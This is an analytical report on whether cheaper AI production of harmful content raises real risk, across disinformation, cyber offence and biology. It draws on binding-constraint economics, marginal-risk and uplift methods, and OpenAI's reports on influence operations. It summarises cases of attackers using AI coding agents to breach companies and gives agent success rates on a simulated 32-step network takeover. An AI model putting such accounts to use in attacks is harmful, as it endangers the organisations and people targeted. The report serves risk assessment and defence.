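# When Cheaper Production of a Harmful Capability Changes the Risk

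## What production cost is, and what else a harmful act needs

Generative AI, software that makes text, images, sound or computer code on request, has cut the cost of making many things that people use to harm one another, including propaganda, fake photographs, hacking tools and dangerous technical advice. Lower costs do not necessarily lead to more harm, and the evidence so far is mixed. Satter (2026) reported for Reuters, in *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, that in autumn 2026 one hacker used AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to break into the websites of more than 100 companies for about $5,000 in AI charges. But cheap AI text and images did not swing the 2024 elections, though many people had predicted that they would.

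AI had made the work cheap in both cases, so the difference must come from what else each act required. Identifying those requirements takes more precise terms, because everyday words such as "cost", "price" and "skill" blur distinctions that matter here.

### Production cost

Production cost is the money, time and labour that go into making the harmful item or tool, before anyone uses it on a victim or an audience. For a false news story, that means the writing and any accompanying picture, and for attack software, the programming and testing. It excludes the cost of use, such as the fee a propagandist pays a platform to show the story to voters. It probably also excludes most of the hacker's $5,000, which bought the agents' hours of work against live websites.

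The price a buyer pays differs from production cost whenever one party makes something and many others obtain it. Training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international panel of experts, yet some developers let anyone download their models for free. Similarly, sellers on underground marketplaces now offer ready-made AI tools for attacks, so criminals can buy a tool instead of building one. The money they need before they can start is then the tool's price, not its production cost.

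The cost of the whole operation is larger still, because it covers everything from the first plan to the last payment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in influence campaigns, getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. In those cases, a propagandist whose model writes every article for free still has to pay most of the campaign's cost.

Skill is harder to separate from production cost, because AI often saves money by replacing skilled labour. Someone who could not program once had to spend months learning or pay a programmer to get a working program. A model can now provide one for a few dollars, which lowers both the cost and the barrier to entry. To keep the terms distinct, this report classifies ability by where it is used. Expertise that goes into making the item counts as production cost, whether the attacker has it, hires it or gets it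 from a model. Skill means the ability that the attacker's side must still exercise outside the making, such as picking a target, recovering when a step fails or handling laboratory equipment. Some of it is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey.

Production is harder to separate from the other things a harmful act needs in computer crime, where an agent may write a tool in the middle of a break-in. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes such a case. The attacker had little ability and relied on two AI coding agents to make the tools and supply much of the skill. The logs contained no confirmation that the attacker sold the stolen data or otherwise profited from it.

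### The attack chain and its inputs

An attack chain is the sequence of steps from intention to harm, all of which must succeed. The phrase comes from computer security, where it refers to the stages of an intrusion: scouting for targets, finding a weakness, exploiting it, and carrying out the attacker's goal. In the wider sense, the chain continues until someone suffers the harm or the attacker gets what he wanted. For example, a thief who copies a customer database but cannot sell it has completed the intrusion without getting the money he wanted.

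Each step needs inputs, and one input may serve several steps. Inputs can partly substitute for one another, as when an attacker with money hires someone with the skill he lacks. Steps can't substitute for one another, so even a polished message fails if it never reaches anyone. The table lists the inputs that matter most across different kinds of harm, along with a harmless parallel, a residents' group that prints leaflets to save the town library.

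| Input | What it supplies | In the leaflet campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Production | The finished item or tool | Writing, laying out and printing the leaflet |
| Skill | Ability that people must exercise beyond the making | Knowing which streets to visit and how to answer a doubtful householder |
| Materials | Physical goods and equipment | Paper, ink, a printer |
| Distribution | Getting content in front of people, through followers, platforms, media or paid promotion | Putting leaflets through letterboxes |
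| Demand | The audience's willingness to seek out, believe or share a message | Householders who read the leaflet and care about the library |
| Cash-out | Turning stolen data or access into money the thief can keep | No theft here; the nearest thing is turning goodwill into signatures that the council will accept |

Suppose the group pays a designer $300 and a delivery firm $900 to reach 10,000 homes. If a free AI design tool replaces the designer, the bill falls by a quarter, but the same homes get a leaflet, and the number of signatures still depends on what residents think of the library. The group could spend the saving on another 3,300 deliveries, which would be a modest gain, but only if the town has more than 10,000 homes. In another town, fifty volunteers are ready to help and most residents already sympathise, but nobody can write or lay out a leaflet. There, the same tool may save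 the library. Economists call the input that most limits the result the binding constraint.

Different harms need different items on the list. A break-in doesn't need an audience, for example, and a rumour doesn't need materials. A fake sexual image of a real person can injure that person even when every viewer knows it is fake, so the harm depends much less on belief than the harm from a political lie does.

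Besides these inputs, a harmful act needs someone who wants to commit it. If nobody does, a fall in cost changes nothing. But lower cost may also make more people willing to act, since people who would never have spent a month on a malicious project might spend an afternoon on one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a related distinction among users of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Many of these users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove the safeguards, so the concern is about the few with a strong motive.

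### Marginal risk

A would-be attacker may already have another way to get what a new tool offers. Marginal risk is the risk that a technology adds beyond what existing tools make possible. The term entered the AI debate through the dispute over open-weight models. One side pointed out that these models could produce dangerous material, and the other replied that a search engine could find it too. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a Columbia meeting, records that a December 2023 policy brief urged people to judge open models relative to closed models or older technologies.

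*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), published two months after the brief, sets out the full method. It builds on threat modelling, the computer security practice of writing down who might attack a system and how. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes the harm that already occurs without open models and the defences already in place, from spam filters to criminal law. The analyst asks what the new model adds only after these steps, then estimates how easily defenders could respond to the addition and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the conclusion.

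The order matters because, without a baseline, it is easy to mistake "the model can explain this" for "the model makes this more likely". Kapoor and colleagues give the example of language models that produce accurate information about pandemic pathogens that anyone can already find on the public internet. They add in a footnote that access to information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack. This shifts the question from what the model knows to which input is holding attackers back.

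"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checks seven published studies of misuse against its steps for assessing risk and finds the analysis incomplete in six. It doesn't conclude that the six were wrong, only that none of them, taken alone, showed an increase in risk. In its own trial analyses, it rates the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. It rates the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because modified open models let non-experts produce images of specific individuals.

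The low estimate of marginal risk for software flaws rested on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. It was a reasonable judgment in February 2024. After the campaigns of 2026, anyone relying on it should first recheck those assumptions. The same applies to any estimate of marginal risk, which holds only for the models and defences of its date. Kapoor and colleagues also note that the method covers only threats that someone has already thought of, and that it cannot settle a release decision alone because it does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks.

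Analysts now apply marginal risk well beyond open models, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it for the release or deployment of any model. Regulators and developers can also use it to decide how closely to examine a model. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an open release that only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere adds little risk, while one that surpasses the best closed models calls for the most intensive testing and outside audit. The framework acknowledges that most current evaluations still do not measure models systematically against these baselines, a gap the 2024 paper criticized more than two years earlier.

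Applying the test release by release can hide a large total increase in risk. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, every release looks harmless compared with its predecessor, yet the tenth leaves the risk about 63% above the starting point (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this accumulation. The remedy is to compare each release with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor, and to state which baseline each estimate uses.

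### Uplift

Marginal risk concerns harm in the world, which is hard to measure and, for the worst harms, impossible to measure ethically. Researchers therefore often measure something narrower called uplift, which is the gain in a person's performance from using AI, compared with similar people working without it. In the cleanest design, they randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, give both groups the same task, and subtract one group's result from the other's. If 40% of the AI group and 25% of the other group finish the task, the uplift is 15 percentage points, which could also be reported as a 60% relative increase.

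Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, so two headlines about it may describe quite different quantities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares their usages. A paper from RAND, an American policy research institute, counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. Anthropic uses the word mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and gives no method for measuring it. OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, has meant improvement from one model version to the next, without involving human volunteers.

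The comparison group matters as much as the definition. Volunteers with a chatbot will look far better against people with no tools than against people with a search engine, which most attackers would otherwise use. If members of the control group secretly use an AI on their phones, the measured uplift shrinks towards zero and the AI looks safer than it is.

Researchers disagree about what such a study should aim for. The trial guidelines recommend strict statistics. They set the threshold for a new causal claim at 0.005, ten times stricter than the customary 0.05, and suggest planning for differences of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimates exist. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size requires roughly 170 to 300 people in each group, which is a lot of novices to put through a working laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from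 AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a trial of a protocol on volunteers, argues instead that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, and should not seek a yes-or-no verdict. Description is more useful for finding out where people get stuck, which is most of the work of identifying a constraint. But it doesn't measure how large an effect is, and a rule that applies above a threshold requires that measurement.

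Neither kind of study measures marginal risk directly. An AI might greatly improve novices' performance at a step that real attackers could already manage by other means, or at one just before a step where nearly all attackers fail. In either case, it would add almost no harm. A small improvement at the step that stops most attackers could add far more.

### Why compare disinformation, cyber offence and biology

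AI lowers the cost of some of the work in all three fields, but the other inputs differ sharply. A propagandist needs an audience that will listen. A hacker seeking money needs no audience but does need a way to collect it. Someone attempting a biological attack needs physical materials and hands-on skill, neither of which a model can supply. Sexual deepfakes are a contrasting fourth case, because the obstacle had been making them.

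The evidence also differs by type of harm. Fraud, fabricated information and cyberattacks are already frequent in the real world, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), and biological misuse is not. Researchers can therefore study actual incidents of propaganda and hacking, but in biology they depend largely on uplift studies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists these studies among its priorities, and several developers report that their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. The Singapore Consensus also says that a major AI-enabled attack may be possible within months or years. The scarcity of incidents does not refute this. It may mean that materials and hands-on skill still hold attackers back, or only that very few people have tried.

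## The binding constraint and its arithmetic

To explain why biological attacks, or any others, are rare, an analyst has to find the binding constraint, which is the input or step that would increase harm the most if it became easier to get or complete. A slack constraint is an input already so plentiful that more of it would add little or no harm. Both definitions depend on the effect of a change, so a list of what is expensive or difficult today doesn't settle which constraint binds.

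Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the yearly harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that each succeeds, and the damage per success. In an invented example, 1,000 attempts a year, a 1% chance of success and $50,000 of damage per success give $500,000 of harm a year. Cheaper production could increase any of the three factors. An input is slack if making it easier to obtain doesn't noticeably change any of them.

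The term "binding constraint" is best known from economic advice to poor countries. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) wanted to help governments choose which reform to attempt first. They assign each distortion in an economy, such as a tax or a badly working credit market, a shadow price, which is the gain in welfare from reducing the distortion slightly. The shadow price is zero where a constraint does not bind. They advise governments to start with the distortion that has the highest shadow price, which may not be the largest distortion. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing would barely affect growth if firms have no projects worth borrowing for.

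In optimisation theory, any constraint with a shadow price above zero is binding, so several can bind at once. In this report, "the binding constraint" means the one that matters most.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues on "bottlenecks" in cyberattack chains, which are stages that require significant cost, expertise or effort. These stages are good candidates for the binding constraint, but a demanding stage may not be binding if nearly everyone who attempts the attack can already get through it, or if a later stage stops them anyway. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, rates a model's cyber capability "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Applying that rule requires first deciding which bottlenecks limit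 the scale of attacks.

### Production as a share of the total cost

Suppose production accounts for a share *s* of an operation's total cost, and AI makes production *k* times cheaper. If other costs stay the same, the total falls from 1 to 1 − *s* + *s*/*k*. The table applies this formula to three invented operations, each with production 100 times cheaper.

| Production's share of total cost | Total cost afterwards | Fall in total cost | Operations that the old budget now buys |
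|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.901 | about 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.505 | about 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.109 | about 89% | 9.2 |

Once *k* is large, its exact size hardly matters. If production became free, the cost reduction in the first row would increase only from 9.9% to 10%. So if AI makes production 100 times cheaper, we can infer little about the change in the operation's cost until someone has estimated production's share of it.

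The value of *k* also depends on how people use the model. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates what propagandists pay for short social media posts, using press reports of wages and quotas at Russian propaganda outfits. A post written by hand cost about 44 cents on average, and one from a language model about one cent, so *k* is about 44 for a propagandist who publishes whatever the model produces. That may be good enough if the aim is only to distract people. But if the quality of each post matters, someone has to review the output, and Musser's highest estimate of the saving is then about 70%, or a *k* of 3.3. Most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's wage, so falling model prices since 2023 have probably changed the estimate less than improvements in reliability, which can make review unnecessary.

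Musser modelled only content production. If that were 20% of a campaign's cost (an invented figure), a 70% saving on it would cut the total cost by 14%.

The number of additional attempts depends on how many would-be actors the old price kept out. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an operation that costs $10,000. Of these, 100 have at least that much money, 110 have at least $9,010, and 600 have at least $1,090. If production accounts for a tenth of the cost, making it a hundred times cheaper lowers the total to $9,010, and ten more people can afford the operation. If production accounts for nine-tenths, the total falls to $1,090, and 500 more can afford it. In a richer population, where 990 of the 1,000 could already pay, even the larger fall would let in at most ten more people, although those already active might do more. These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable count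 of the people who would commit real crimes at a lower price.

### Items made and items delivered

An actor can't always use what it saves on production to get more of whatever is scarce. In the extreme case, where it can't do so at all, its output is the number of items it can make or the number it can deliver, whichever is smaller. Suppose a campaign writes 1,000 posts a day and can put 1,000 in front of readers. If AI lets it write 100,000, readers still see 1,000. A second campaign also writes 1,000 posts a day but has enough followers to deliver 50,000. The same AI multiplies its output by fifty, at which point delivery becomes the limit.

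Few real operations are so rigid, since a better post may travel further without help. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) study a whole economy in which this elasticity is below one, so that tasks mostly complement each other. For two tasks and an elasticity of one half, their formula reduces to 1/(1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the amounts of each task done. If both are 100, output is 50. A hundredfold increase in *a* raises output to 99, and no increase can raise it above 100, the amount of the scarcer task.

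Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any more tasks. If harmful operations resemble economies in this respect, another tenfold fall in the price of text would matter less than AI learning to do a step that people still do. This is an analogy, since they studied firms, not criminals, but it is a reason to track how many steps AI can perform as well as the price of each.

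### A chain in which every step must succeed

In a hypothetical operation, the actor has a 50% chance of making a workable item, then a 10% chance of getting it to the target, and a 20% chance of achieving the goal. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%.

Perfecting the first step raises the total to 2%, perfecting the second raises it to 10%, and perfecting the third raises it to 5%. In general, no improvement to a step with probability *p* can multiply the total by more than 1/*p*. For small proportional improvements, the choice of step doesn't matter, because making any step 10% likelier to succeed raises the total by the same 10%. Delivery is the binding step in this example because it has the most room to improve.

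*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models an attack step by step. It puts the chance of success at close to 100% for both scouting and gathering resources, so it does not break either step down further. AI could make these steps faster or cheaper, but it could hardly raise their chance of success.

A defender who halves the probability of success at any step halves the total, even if that step was the easiest for the attacker. Halving the production step from 0.5 to 0.25, for example, lowers the total from 0.01 to 0.005 (0.25 × 0.1 × 0.2). Cheaper production can raise the total by a factor of at most 1/*p*, but that limit doesn't apply to how far a safeguard can lower it. Controls on production can therefore still reduce the risk when production is no longer the binding constraint. Whether anyone can still halve that step once the tools are widely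 available is a separate question.

The simple chain can mislead because AI may improve many steps together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI now supports cyberattackers at several stages. If each of the three invented probabilities rises by half, the total more than triples, to 3.4%. The chain can also mislead because a step may have alternative routes. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one works, so blocking one removes a little less than half of the risk at that step.

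Combining estimates for separate steps may also give a misleading overall probability. Anterola and colleagues took step probabilities from the 2025 study's ransomware scenario, and multiplying them gives about 0.084. On a simulated corporate network that requires 32 steps to take over, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the simulated attack has a different goal and a fixed way in. With only ten runs, GPT-5.5's score is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. But part of the gap may have a more general cause. An agent good enough to pass the early steps is probably also good at the later ones, because the same abilities help at every step, and multiplying the average probabilities for each step doesn't account for this.

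Jones (2026) raises a different objection to reasoning from weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, since someone who damages one link of a chain can do great harm, as in an attack on the financial system. The chain in his argument is the victim's, and the attacker still has to complete every step of the attack. A society's dependence on many connected parts can raise the damage from each successful attack while the attacker's own weak links lower the number of successes.

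### Retries

A low chance of success protects a target only if the attacker can't keep trying. If each try has an 8% chance of success, the chance that twelve tries all fail is 0.92¹², or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Cheaper production makes retries more attractive, which is one of the main ways it can raise harm even without improving any single attempt. The 63% figure assumes that the tries are independent and that failures cost the attacker nothing and go unnoticed.

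If an attacker makes the same attempt twelve times against the same defence, the attempts are not independent, and the chance of success may stay at 8% because whatever stopped the first attempt will stop the rest. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that this is why today's mass attacks, such as computer worms, typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. He expects AI to make the attempts more varied. His model then gives the chance of a breach after *N* independent attempts as 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)ᴺ, where *n* is the number of defences and *p* is the chance that each one fails.

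The same formula shows how much an extra defence helps. Three defences that each fail 43% of the time give an attacker the 8% chance above. Adding a fourth, equally weak defence raises the number of tries needed to reach 63% from about 12 to about 29, and having ten raises it to about 4,600. Lohn concludes that a small increase in the number or quality of defences can offset an exponential increase in attempts. But this depends on the defences failing independently, so two products that share a flaw count as one.

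If each failure has a 20% chance of alerting the defender, who then shuts the attacker out permanently, the chance of success within twelve tries drops from 63% to about 30%.

If a try costs $100 and has an 8% chance of winning $1,000, it is worth $80 on average, so a rational thief doesn't try even once. At $10 a try, he keeps trying.

Attackers who learn from failure do better than independent retries would suggest. In the invented three-step chain, an attacker who starts again after every failure needs 100 attempts on average, while one who repeats only the failed step needs 2 + 10 + 5 = 17. Lohn also considers attackers who learn from failure, and finds that defending against them depends on detection. In his example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences that take about 20 tries each to break, and every try has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker. The chance that any of them gets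 through all 15 is under 5%.

### When a fall in cost matters

These models suggest six conditions under which cheaper production is likely to increase harm. None is strictly necessary, and each can fail in ways that are easy to overlook.

Cheaper production matters more when production is a large share of the total cost, but that share shrinks as production gets cheaper. If an operation spends 90% of its money on production, a hundredfold fall in production cost reduces that share to about 8%, so a second hundredfold fall would cut the total by only about 8%. A 2022 estimate of the share is of little use if AI has since made the item nearly free.

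Even a small saving can be enough if it takes an actor past a profit or budget threshold. An operation that costs $1,000 and earns $950 is not worth doing. If the cost falls by a tenth, it makes a $50 profit each time, and the thief may repeat it indefinitely. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article about profit-seeking criminals written when two billion people were online, centres its analysis on the profit threshold. The average gain must exceed the average cost over all attempts, including the failures and the work of finding victims and collecting the money. The threshold also affects how selective criminals must be. If one person in 10,000 would be a profitable target and one attempt in 20 has to pay off, the criminal needs to find traits 500 times more common among profitable targets than among other people. If attempts become ten times cheaper, only one in 200 has to succeed,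 and the figure falls to 50. Actors who want influence or revenge are limited by their budget rather than by a profit threshold.

For cheaper production to change the risk, the old price must have kept people out. There is evidence that high prices sometimes do this. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted that the high initial cost of building an attack on a new software flaw would make mass attackers slow to build one, and they found that pattern in a large data set of real attacks. But some of the people a price excludes may not want to act anyway.

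A failed attack should cost the attacker little, but the difference between a small cost and none is larger than it seems. If attacks were free, the article on scale argues, criminals would attack every target continuously, and today's volume of spam would seem surprisingly small. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. This assumes that researching each victim takes human labour, a cost that AI reduces, so the conclusion needs to be checked again for each type of fraud.

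For a count of items to measure harm, each additional item should do harm by itself. A fake sexual image can hurt the person it depicts even if a thousand fakes of other people are in circulation. But the thousandth false story about the same candidate competes with the other 999 for the same readers, so counting the stories overstates the harm.

Finally, the later steps must be able to expand. A campaign that can buy more advertising will turn cheaper content into a larger audience, but one that depends on three trusted public figures can't easily find a fourth. A step that can't expand this month may be able to within a year.

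### Two objections

Critics can object that no single input limits actors, because they can substitute one for another. This is a reasonable objection, and the cost-share model already partly allows for it. If a propagandist can move every dollar saved on writing into distribution, free production multiplies reach by 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the budget that writing used to take. Reach becomes about 1.1 times as large if that share was a tenth, and ten times as large if it was nine-tenths. The savings can therefore loosen a constraint, but only as far as the actor's earlier spending on production allows.

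Labour can move in the same way. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that workers freed from automated tasks can shift to the remaining ones, and notes that bottlenecks are weaker in that case than if workers are slow to move. In a gang, some of the people who used to write the messages can now recruit accomplices or negotiate with victims, but writing and negotiating are different skills. The idea of a binding constraint would be weakened most if abundant items could directly replace the scarce input, for example if large numbers of free posts won the followers that a campaign would otherwise have bought. Whether they can is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between platforms.

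The other objection is that cheaper production creates new uses. An analyst estimates production's share of the cost from existing operations, so the sample omits the operations that production costs prevented, which are exactly the cases where production was binding. More data on existing operations can't remove this serious bias. A better method is to list the acts that people would plausibly commit if the item were free, and check each one against every step from making the item to causing harm. Many will fail at a later step, because a new use still needs its own distribution, victims or way to collect money. The uses that need little beyond the item itself deserve the most attention.

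### Signs that show which constraint binds

Analysts seldom see inside a criminal or covert operation, so they must infer the constraint from outside. Growth economists face a similar problem with whole countries. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani (2021) list four signs that they credit to earlier work by Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner. If an input is binding, its price should be high, more of it should produce more growth, people should be trying to get round the shortage, and businesses that use little of it should do better than those that use a lot. The last sign is nicknamed "camels and hippos", because a desert has many camels and hardly any hippos.

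Hausmann and colleagues compare Brazil with El Salvador to show how to identify a binding constraint. In the 1990s both countries saved little, invested little and had poorly educated workforces, so a list of what each lacked would have led to the same diagnosis. They differed in the cost of borrowing. Brazil's overnight interest rate, after inflation, was above 30% in 1998, and the country had borrowed heavily abroad. El Salvador paid some of the lowest rates in the region, and its banks had more money than local borrowers wanted. When Salvadorans working abroad began sending home much more money, domestic savings fell by almost the same amount and investment didn't rise. A shortage of savings was therefore holding Brazil back, while El Salvador lacked projects worth investing in.

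The case contains three of the most useful signs for finding the binding constraint in a harmful operation. One is the price of intermediate goods, which one actor makes and another needs to continue. If stolen passwords sell for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts, passwords are probably plentiful and some later step is scarce. Unused stocks are another sign that the constraint lies elsewhere, as idle money was in Salvadoran banks. A thief with thousands of unused logins does not need a faster way to steal more.

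However, Santos and Hani warn that rationing or subsidies can make an observed price meaningless, and underground markets distort prices in other ways. A stolen password, for example, may be cheap because buyers expect most of those on sale to be fake or already cancelled. It is better to compare the price with how often the goods work.

An actor's budget gives a rough measure of each input's share of the cost. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation known for political trolling, had an estimated budget of $10 million in 2014. About half was set aside for cash payments, which Musser takes to be mostly the salaries of its 600 staff. Even if all of that half had paid for writing, which is unlikely, a 70% saving on writing would have cut the total budget by 35%. Budgets omit some of the scarcest inputs, however, such as an audience's trust.

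The strongest evidence about which constraint binds comes from cases where one was lifted, because these come closest to showing the effect that the definition describes. If an input became much cheaper and harm did not rise, just as investment did not rise in El Salvador, the input was probably not binding. This inference is weaker if defenders improved over the same period or if actors had not yet had time to adapt. A rise in harm is also ambiguous if other inputs became cheaper at the same time, so the most informative cases are those where one group gained access to the input and a similar group did not.

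Even a clear finding about which constraint is binding applies only to the time it describes. Modest reforms in the Dominican Republic set off more than a decade of rapid growth, so its weak institutions did not seem to matter much. A banking crisis ended the boom in 2002, and Hausmann and colleagues suggest that growth itself had made those institutions more damaging until they became the binding constraint.

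## Distribution as the constraint in disinformation

Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive. Like El Salvador's savings, it provides a test of whether an outcome changes when an input becomes far more plentiful. Language models have made passable text almost free, and image and video models are doing the same for pictures. If the work of making content had been holding propagandists back, their audiences should have grown sharply. Yet most of the AI-assisted campaigns that OpenAI exposed in 2026 had small audiences on social media, and those that reached more people usually did so through news sites or accounts that already had readers.

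### Why more items need not mean more views

In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay review the evidence from the 2024 elections and argue that people overestimated AI's influence on them. Even if people used generative AI only to make misinformation, they argue, an item would have no effect until somebody saw it, and they call this the main bottleneck. Voters' time and attention are limited, and during an election they already face more messages and advertisements than they can take in.

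Scarce attention does not by itself show that distribution is the constraint on disinformation, because producing more false posts can increase their share of views. If a feed picks posts at random from a pool of 1,000, of which 10 are false, false posts get about 1% of views. If AI raises the number of false posts to 100 and the number of other posts stays the same, false posts get about 9% of views, even though people spend no more time reading.

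The argument therefore also assumes that platforms and readers give some posts far more views than others. Platforms rank posts, and users tend to see more from the accounts they follow. Simon and Altay add that most people rely on a few trusted sources for political news, and that those sources risk their reputations if they share fakes. They suggest that a poor video from an old phone would have far more impact if the BBC shared it than a polished video from an ordinary user. AI can hardly make an unknown account trustworthy, even if it improves the account's videos.

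The remaining premise is that false items were already cheap to make. Anyone can put a wrong caption on a real photograph or tell a lie. Operators also had plenty to post before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Working from the size of data files that Twitter released, Musser estimated that by December 2021 accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million inauthentic tweets, and accounts linked to Turkey about 15 million. Many of the Saudi and Egyptian posts were automated quotations from the Quran, so a language model could have improved the quality a good deal, even though it wasn't needed for volume.

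Propagandists were also slow to adopt better tools. Musser notes that deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations long after the technology existed, although some analysts in the 2010s had predicted a wave of them. He suspects that the early tools were too hard to use. If so, today's software has largely removed a real barrier. Simon and Altay argue instead that crude fakes already served their purpose, in which case easier tools change little.

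They do allow that AI content could matter more in a "data void", a subject with little information in circulation. A false claim about a town council candidate may face almost no competition, because few people have written about her. The number of false items in circulation is therefore a better guide to the risk in a small local race than in a presidential one.

### How unevenly false content reaches people

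Attention to false content is uneven among readers as well as among publishers. Simon and Altay quote Budak and colleagues' review of behavioural research, which found that exposure to false and inflammatory content online is low overall and "concentrated among a narrow fringe" of people with strong motives to look for it.

Suppose 10,000 people view false posts 100,000 times, an average of ten each. If 100 people account for 80,000 of those views, they see 800 posts each, while the other 9,900 see about two. Doubling the supply of false posts would have little effect on the heavy readers, who already have more than they can read, so a new post would mostly replace an older one. The other 9,900 weren't looking for false posts, and would see more only if a platform or someone they follow showed them more.

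When exposure is concentrated, a small number of people can produce a large total of views, so a campaign's view count may greatly overstate how many voters it reached. The content can still do harm. A hundred heavily exposed people may include the few who would threaten an election official, and those few would not show up in an average over the whole population.

### The audiences that AI-assisted operations reached

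OpenAI regularly reports on covert influence operations, campaigns to sway opinion that hide who is running them, that it finds among its users. By October 2025 it had reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including scam and hacking networks (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). The operators had repeatedly added AI to methods they already used.

In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI reports that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven posts with a single prompt. Six different X accounts published six of them. One post drew more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another drew 57 views from an account with 827 followers. Because the same model wrote all the posts at the same time, OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the difference better than the use of AI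 did.

This is close to a natural experiment, though a very small one. The posts had different wording and were not randomly assigned to accounts. The follower counts are from a day in January 2026 and may have been different when the posts appeared. Still, the larger account had over 700 times as many followers and got over 2,600 times as many views, and a difference in wording is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

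OpenAI compares whole operations using the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, which rates campaigns from 1 to 6 by how far they spread beyond the place where they started. Besides the February cases, the table draws on two OpenAI reports from 2026, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August).

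| Operation | Reach on social media | Reach elsewhere | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina (February) | Facebook pages with a few hundred followers; fewer than ten reactions to a typical post | Articles on Argentine news sites | Low Category 4 |
| "No Bell", praising Russia to African readers (February) | One page with about 3,000 followers, three with almost none | Articles on African news sites | Low Category 4 |
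| "Tech and Tariffs", criticising American technology policy, probably from China (June) | Little or no visible engagement with most posts | None found | Category 1 |
| International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank promoted from Russia (August) | Few views for typical posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Some signs of spread to real audiences | Low Category 3 |

The two operations with the highest ratings had tiny followings of their own. They were rated highly because news sites ran their articles, which the scale counts as a breakout into mainstream media regardless of how many people read them. OpenAI found 53 online articles under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin" but no credible evidence that such a scholar exists.

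These placements may be evidence that production still matters. A small newsroom short of material might accept a fluent, free article that it would have turned down in clumsy English, in which case AI would have widened distribution by improving the content. But OpenAI could not establish how the Argentine sites came to accept the articles. The Rybar user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of client services that included paid publication in French-language media, so some operators may simply buy the space. The two explanations call for different remedies, and cheap writing is important only under the first.

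The Burke Institute's operators also had little need for AI to produce content in bulk. Investigators checked 36 articles linked to experts on its website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. The operators used ChatGPT to write promotional posts and replies that led readers to the site. The operation's largest visible asset was its group of Telegram channels, whose followers may overlap or include fake accounts.

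Earlier results were similar. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that none of the cases in a previous OpenAI set had gone above Category 2, even though the operators had also generated replies to their own posts.

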